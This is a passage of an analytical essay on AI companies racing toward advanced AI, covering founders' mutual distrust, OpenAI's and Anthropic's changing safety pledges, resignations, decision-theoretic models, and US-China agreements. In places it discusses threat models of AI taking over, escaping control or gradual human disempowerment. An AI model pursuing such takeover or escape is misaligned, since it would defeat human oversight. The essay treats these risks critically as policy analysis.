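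Musk's distrust was partly personal. He thought Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously, and Page had reportedly called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be terrible if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". One participant in the online discussion of the emails finds this fear strange, since DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, seems to have quite ordinary humanist values.

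OpenAI's founders soon had the same fear about each other. When they were negotiating over a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control. He said he would soon have only about a quarter of the influence on a 16-member board. Two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, replied that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same email, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement either. Musk left OpenAI's board the following year.

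Amodei and several former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In a television interview that April, he said that OpenAI was teaching its AI to be politically correct and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he thought would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. OpenAI later complained that Musk had told the company it would fail, "started a competitor", and then sued it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed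 plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

Three times in eight years, people worried about who would build advanced AI responded by starting another company to build it. Their motives were surely mixed. Another participant in the discussion of the emails suspects that if Page hadn't alarmed Musk, Musk would have found some other reason to do it himself.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's founders knew that they might be making a race worse. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried about a race late in the development of artificial general intelligence, without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would be decided case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within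 two years.

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building advanced AI, and to help it instead, is a good idea because it would remove a competitor when a close race was most dangerous. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the AI Safety Index's expert reviewers graded it the most careful of nine companies. Anyone who accepted both the forecast and the grade would think the pledge's conditions were nearly or already met, yet OpenAI is competing with Anthropic as hard as ever. It may doubt Anthropic's forecast or values, but OpenAI was founded because its founders didn't trust the company in the lead, so it was always unlikely to decide that a leading rival deserved its help.

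In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) doesn't mention stepping aside. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in 2025, so it hasn't formally withdrawn the promise. But in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, Desmarais (2026) concludes that the company will no longer step aside. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

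### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic has the most developed argument for racing as a safety measure. Its constitution for Claude describes the company's strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic concedes in the same document that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. In the September essay, Amodei describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian powers, and hopes to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

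The argument starts from the premise that advanced AI is coming anyway, which is plausible for one company deciding alone. But even if AI would arrive without the company, it wouldn't necessarily arrive as soon, so the company also has to ask how fast AI would come without it.

The next premise is that safety researchers need access to the best models. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, which is a good reason to study frontier models now. But he also thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach much about dangerous AI, which implies that Anthropic learned little about the most important dangers in its first two years at the frontier. Anthropic could reply that it had to be at the frontier then to be there now. Outsiders can also study frontier models if companies give them access, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI limited that investigation,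 whereas a company with its own models doesn't need permission.

Anthropic also expects good practice to spread. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for the argument, because an outside critic could hardly have persuaded rival companies to adopt such rules. But bad practice can spread in the same way, because companies have less reason to keep their promises when the one with the best reputation weakens its own.

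Finally, a leading company can influence the laws governments write. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules for the most advanced models, including letting the government block those that are too risky. Officials listen to him partly because Anthropic builds such models. But Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, and Karpf thinks Amodei supports only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage.

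Karpf's charge is hard to prove, because a careful company would gain from strict safety rules even if it wanted them for honest reasons. A more serious problem is that laws modeled on companies' policies can have the same weaknesses. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can rewrite the framework if they publish their reasons. A company's influence on government also lasts only as long as the government accepts it. Anthropic's contracts gave it a say in how the Pentagon used Claude until the Pentagon objected and turned to OpenAI.

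### What a new company adds to the race

Even if all four premises are true, a new company also speeds up the others, and the argument leaves out this drawback. OpenAI's launch shows how this happens. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because anything less would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months.

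Competition also affected what companies released. Google demonstrated a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public until OpenAI's ChatGPT became very popular at the end of 2022. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI set one off anyway when it released ChatGPT.

In June 2026, The New Republic put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion and OpenAI's at $862 billion. Much of the money invested in them would have gone into AI anyway, but probably not all of it. Investors who distrust one laboratory's leaders can now back another, and researchers who would never have worked for Google or Musk can work for Anthropic.

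Suppose three companies are racing with equal chances of winning, and each would have a 20% risk of catastrophe if it won. A fourth company joins with the same chance of winning as the others but a risk of only 10%. The overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%, because the safer company wins a quarter of the time. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, the new company has made the world more dangerous despite being safer than its rivals.

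Someone could regret that Anthropic was founded and still want it to continue, because leaving the race is a different decision from joining it. If the fourth company closed, the overall risk would go back up to 20% unless the others slowed down. They might not, since they would already have the staff and chips and be used to working fast.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

A careful company also has to stay careful while it competes. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if its models became too capable for its safety measures, but it dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.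 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models (roughly, those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one). If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has matched their safety.

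Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the most likely situation, since the leading companies are close to one another and some do badly on safety tests. It is also the situation in which a company would give up the most by promising to pause. In that case, Anthropic says it will pursue publicly stated safety goals, publish regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders, and decide for itself whether the benefits justify continuing.

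Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though he admits that people could easily get the impression of a firmer promise. The reasoning is sound, though limited. In the four-company example, the world gets more dangerous if Anthropic stops and nobody follows.

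But Anthropic already had less careful rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. By 2026, it had more to lose by stopping and might have to stop sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and reports that some people now consider laboratories' safety promises worthless. That goes too far, because companies do keep many of their promises, but the change weakens the original case for Anthropic. People who joined or supported the company because it would stop even if its competitors didn't must now rely on its judgement when the time comes.

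### The people who left

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). His post drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

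Coxon's account is more moderate than the headlines. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also sensed "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have missed a lot, but he left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

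*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Joe Benton had left the team about two weeks earlier to join the evaluation organization METR. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

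Anthropic acknowledged the risks and admitted that it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman agreed, but neither company offered to slow down alone.

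On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings and fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would solve them in time.

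An employee can answer Bengio with the companies' own argument on a smaller scale: "If I leave, someone less careful will take my job." Sometimes this is true. A security engineer who could stop the next escape should probably stay, and a safety team that resigned all at once would leave the models to people who worry less. But an employee who stays also makes the company more productive and improves its reputation, and Benton's move shows that people can work on the same problems from outside. Anyone who stays for this reason should be able to name something they have stopped or changed.

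### When everyone trusts themselves most

OpenAI's founders trusted themselves more than they trusted Google, Anthropic's founders trusted themselves more than OpenAI, and Musk came to trust himself more than any of them. The symmetry objection to racing on grounds of character is that if everyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals is justified in racing, everyone will race.

If four companies each think they are the safest, at least three are wrong, so a founder whose only evidence is their own confidence has at most a 25% chance of being right. In the earlier example, a fourth company with half its rivals' risk would do more good than harm as long as the haste it caused added less than 2.5 percentage points of risk. If it has only a 25% chance of being that safe and is otherwise no safer than its rivals, that limit falls to about 0.6 points.

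The unilateralist's curse, which can lead the most optimistic developer to launch an unsafe AI, also applies to founding companies. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

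Suppose starting an AI company would make the world worse by 1 unit. Several groups each estimate the effect, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single group has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the company would do good. With five groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 58%, even though none is biased or selfish.

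Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, such as by acting only if a majority would agree. In the same example, a majority rule would cut the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%. The rule works less well when people share the same errors. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and moved in the same circles, so a vote among their friends might not have corrected much. The rule also gives less guidance to someone joining an existing race, who no longer decides whether there will be one.

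The symmetry objection can't show that no company should ever race, because some people are right to think highly of themselves. A skilled surgeon shouldn't refuse to operate just because bad surgeons are confident too. But the skilled surgeon has a record of past operations that a bad surgeon couldn't match. A company needs similar evidence, and its sincerity isn't enough, since nearly all founders are sincere.

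The most useful evidence of which company is safest is hard to fake. Suppose the safest of the four companies would pass some test 80% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If a company passed, the chance that it was the safest would rise from 25% to about 57%. A mission statement that any of them would have published leaves the chance at 25%. Outsiders can look at how a company's models behave in independent tests, whether it has kept promises that became hard to keep, and whether it gives anyone outside the power to stop it.

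Anthropic does fairly well by these measures. It has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, and it gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its last two restrictions. It also instructs Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help Anthropic seize power illegitimately. But it abandoned its pledge to pause, and no outsider can yet make it stop. xAI's founder distrusted its rivals at least as strongly, yet xAI got a failing grade in the same index. The evidence supports preferring Anthropic to xAI, but it doesn't show that the world is safer because both joined the race.

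### The atomic bomb

The scientists who began the American atomic bomb project had better reasons for fear than any AI company has. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, asked other physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939, and within days two German scientists wrote to their army that a new explosive might be possible. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized.

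Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began in earnest, the German army gave up on building one in time for the war, so the Americans had no real competitor for most of the race. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done, but the Manhattan Project didn't stop or slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

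Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He had joined because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb effort, he asked to go home, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy.

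Rotblat also described why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and that they could help control it afterwards. Some were afraid leaving would damage their careers. People at AI companies give similar reasons today, including the hope of having influence later.

OpenAI's reason for racing also changed during the race. Its founders first worried about Google. In July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". By 2024, Altman was warning about authoritarian governments. Each worry may have been justified when it arose. But if a project's leaders always find a new rival, they can always use the same argument to keep racing.

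The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways. The Americans overestimated a secret German programme, whereas today's AI companies can test one another's released models within hours, so the competition is probably real. An atomic bomb also does nothing until someone uses it, and apart from a brief worry about igniting the atmosphere, the project's scientists didn't have to fear that their invention would escape their control. Haste therefore added much less risk than it could with advanced AI.

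An AI company that stops today has several competitors a few months behind it, and its chief executive can't order them to stop too. This is the biggest difference from the Manhattan Project, which Roosevelt could have stopped because one government controlled all of it. At the end of 1944 no other country was within years of a bomb, so the United States could have paused for months without losing its lead. A pause might even have slowed the Soviet Union, whose spies were copying American designs.

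## What racing should be compared with

No government or company can end AI development on its own, so whether racing is worthwhile depends on what an actor could do instead. America, for example, could stop unilaterally, slow down only as far as its lead allows, reach an agreement with China that both sides can verify, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far and accept the same threat from China. The break-even rule gives a different result for each alternative.

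### Four alternatives

Racing looks best when compared with stopping alone, which gives up most of America's chance of being first and lowers the risk only a little, because China's AI would still be dangerous. In a March 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith lists reasons an actor might drop out anyway. It might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It could also continue doing safety research and sharing the results.

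Slowing within a lead only slightly lowers the chance of winning, so even a modest drop in risk makes it better than racing. But the extra time lasts only as long as the lead. An agreement slows both sides and so reduces the risk from both countries' AI. It may lower America's chance of being first more than slowing within its lead would, but it also reduces risk much more. Racing is better than an agreement only if the extra chance of winning outweighs the full reduction in risk.

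*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls "mutually assured AI malfunction". States would derail any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, secretly if possible, then with open cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. States that expected this would not make the attempt. In terms of the break-even rule, deterrence replaces some of the risk of losing control of AI with a risk of war.

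The table gives illustrative numbers for these options. It sets v, the value of a Chinese success relative to an American one, at 0.5 and treats a nuclear war as no better than a catastrophe.

| What America does | Its chance of being first | Risk of catastrophe | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 80% | 30% | 0.63 |
| Stops alone | 10% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Slows within its lead | 75% | 20% | 0.70 |
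| Makes an agreement that both sides keep | 60% | 5% | 0.76 |
| Relies on threats of sabotage | 60% | 15%, plus a 10% risk of nuclear war | 0.61 |

Racing is much better than stopping alone here, but an agreement is better than both, so a comparison with stopping alone would be a bad reason to choose racing. The order changes with v. If survival is all that matters, v is 1 and racing comes last, behind even stopping alone. If a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction, v is 0 and slowing within the lead comes first at 0.60, followed by the agreement at 0.57 and racing at 0.56.

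### The argument of *Against racing to AGI*

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad idea even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that racers believe they face, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change the payoffs in three steps. Each number below is what one country gets.

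| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the full costs of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With smaller gains from winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With workable alternatives | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks of racing are greater because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. An AI with its own goals could take over, or a small group could use an obedient one to rule the world. A country that feared defeat could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could pile up until society broke down. People could also gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lost control, even if every AI obeyed. Solving alignment would directly address only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which faster AI research can't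 speed up much.

Racing also wastes safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

The gains from racing are smaller because winning may not bring a decisive advantage, especially if the runner-up stays close by stealing the leader's models or attacking its data centers. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement might widen the gap, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI and so be unable to use its lead.

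Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value they assign to both sides holding back, from 3 to 5, because deterrence and cooperation would make the world safer than simply not racing. They favor cooperation, which could include shared safety tests, joint research and penalties for breaking the rules. They are unsure about deterrence. Sabotage can't stop people from inventing better algorithms, so it only delays progress. If AI projects become very hard to hack, missiles are the only threat left, and a country might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there. In defense of deterrence, they note that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war. If racing carried the same 10% risk as deterrence in the earlier table, its value would fall to about 0.57, below that of deterrence.

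### An actor that expects its rival to cheat

The first two steps of the argument don't give a distrustful country a reason to hold back. In the third row of the table, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 in both cases) and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true of strict dominance, but a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

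In the last row, holding back is better if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. This is encouraging, but it depends on the payoff of 5 for both sides holding back. If that payoff were 3.5, the chance would have to be above two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, and the order alone isn't enough to work out how much doubt a country can tolerate. Someone who doubts that cooperation will work also has no reason to accept the 5.

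*Against racing to AGI* has a better reply, which is that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China would hold back if America did, but only a 10% chance if America raced. Then, even in the third row, holding back is worth 1.5 on average and racing 1.2. The argument therefore works for an actor that is unsure what its rival will do and whose restraint has real influence. It fails if the rival has already made up its mind, and the paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

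It considers such certainty unrealistic. In 2025 it denied that a race was under way, citing low government investment in frontier models and the continued movement of researchers between countries. American rhetoric has made that denial harder to maintain, though China's reluctance to buy American H200 chips is still consistent with it.

### Whether to pause before negotiating

In the AI Futures Project's December 1 reply to Amodei, Lifland calls for America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

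Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that. His worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to stopping alone for good, but a weaker one to Lifland's plan, in which America starts again before China overtakes it. Still, he may be right that stopping is infeasible for now, since Trump rejected even a slowdown in September.

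They also disagree about how much time safety needs. Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence. Amodei's proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. If safety needs many years, only an agreement with China could provide that much time.

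Whether the pause is a good gamble depends on how much of the lead it uses up. Suppose China would sign an agreement only after an American pause, and the values in the first table are right. If a failed pause lowered the value of slowing within the lead from 0.70 to 0.68, pausing would be worthwhile if the chance of an agreement were above 25%. If it lowered that value to 0.60, the chance would have to be above about 63%. A short pause with a firm date for reviewing the talks is therefore much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

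Carlsmith wants to build the ability to slow AI development before deciding how much to use it. Opponents of restraint who admit that AI might kill everyone unless people slow it down are in effect saying that, if so, "our plan is to die". Carlsmith would require AI companies to show that their systems are safe in at least as much detail as nuclear plants and airlines do. He is fairly pessimistic even about national laws, and more so about international restraint, though international restraint could at least take advantage of the fact that few companies supply advanced chips.

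A slowdown could also do harm. It might concentrate power in whoever enforced it, strengthen the position of authoritarian governments, or delay progress that then arrived all at once. Carlsmith accepts that these harms could one day count against a particular slowdown, even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remained. Lifland would probably reply that building the means to slow down takes political will, and that a pause is the clearest way to show it. Carlsmith's approach suits someone very unsure how dangerous AI is, but it works only if governments finish building those means before they need them.

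### What governments and companies tried in 2026

China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's first plan within two days. The headline of Stan's report summed up the ministry's response as calling the plan "a Cold War script". But Xi pressed for safeguards later that month at a White House summit where Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. ("Super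 intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

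These contacts make an accidental war less likely and show that the rivals can agree on something. The Biden administration had already secured a similar commitment about nuclear weapons. But a rule about who may order an attack doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

American companies have come closer to discussing such a limit. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development.

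But supporters of a limit disagree about what it should apply to. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match, while Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An agreement with China would have to define the limit so that inspectors could check compliance.

### Talk of winning, and a lead as bargaining power

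An agreement has to give each side more than it expects to get by racing. Suppose each country cares only about its own share of influence over the future, and racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If America has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 56% of the influence on average and China expects 14%. An agreement with a 5% risk of catastrophe leaves 95% to divide, so the two countries can bargain over the 25 points beyond the 70% they expect in total from racing.

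Talk of winning can use up those points. If America thinks its chance is 80% and China thinks its own is 60%, America won't accept less than 56% and China won't accept less than 42%. That adds up to 98%, which is more than any agreement can give them. A leader who tells voters that victory is certain, and believes it, makes a deal harder to reach. So does saying the danger is small, because if racing adds no risk, avoiding a race gains nothing for the two sides to divide.

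Such talk also makes defensive measures look like threats, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a critic who faults Amodei for ignoring it. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher whom Stan quotes, argues that once people say AI will decide national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". China would then have reason to treat a safety proposal from Anthropic as a move by the American government.

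Competition needn't prevent every agreement, though. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in the same interview in which he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. The understanding didn't set either country back in the race, but a limit on development would.

Anthropic holds that democracies have to lead in order to shape the rules for AI. In the example, a lead helps America get better terms. With an 80% chance of winning, it could hold out for up to 81 of the 95 points, compared with 60 at a 50% chance. The room for an agreement is 25 points in both cases, because it comes from the lower risk, not the lead.

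A large lead can also make a deal less likely. America may see no need for one, and China may refuse terms that would keep it permanently behind. China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will catch up, and recommends that America use its lead while it lasts to offer conditional cooperation, without rushing to exploit its advantage. A lead is useful in bargaining only if America is willing to trade some of it, for instance by relaxing chip controls in return for inspections. Bessent and Amodei both want to keep those controls.

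### What each side would need to know

Each country would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for before it could trust an agreement on development. It would also need to know how capable the other's unreleased models were, and whether those models were already building their successors. Large data centers are fairly easy to find, but checking what happens inside them is harder, because an inspector who can see that a training run obeys the rules might also learn how to copy it. Researchers are working on ways to prove that a run complies without revealing how to copy it.

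Cheating would restore the case for racing if it went undetected long enough to matter. Suppose secret Chinese cheating would leave America no better off than if it had stopped alone, which was worth 0.41 in the first table. The agreement is then better than racing if the chance of such cheating is below about 37%, but better than slowing within the lead only if the chance is below about 17%. Someone who put the chance at 25% should therefore choose slowing within the lead over both the agreement and racing.

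An agreement not to race can be better than racing even if inspectors miss some violations. If China had a 50% chance of trying to cheat, and getting caught would send both countries back to racing, the agreement would be better than racing if inspectors caught about 40% of attempts in time. The risk of getting caught might also discourage China from trying.

Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. An inspection system that finds every large data center today could, in five years, miss a small one that is as dangerous as today's large ones. The agreement's limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved, or compliance would gradually become impossible to verify.

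False alarms could also restart the race. If American intelligence mistook an ordinary data center for a secret project, America might resume at full speed, and China would follow. The incident channel agreed in September could help by letting China explain itself, but America would still need a way to check the explanation.

Cheating also has to have consequences once it is detected. Economic sanctions might not deter a government that expected to control the future if it won. Carlsmith mentions a harsher possibility, in which rivals cooperate to build data centers that can easily be attacked if the agreement breaks down. That would make cheating risky but also bring back the danger of war that comes with deterrence by sabotage. If America caught China cheating early, while America was still ahead, it could instead go back to slowing within its lead, which is better than racing in the example.
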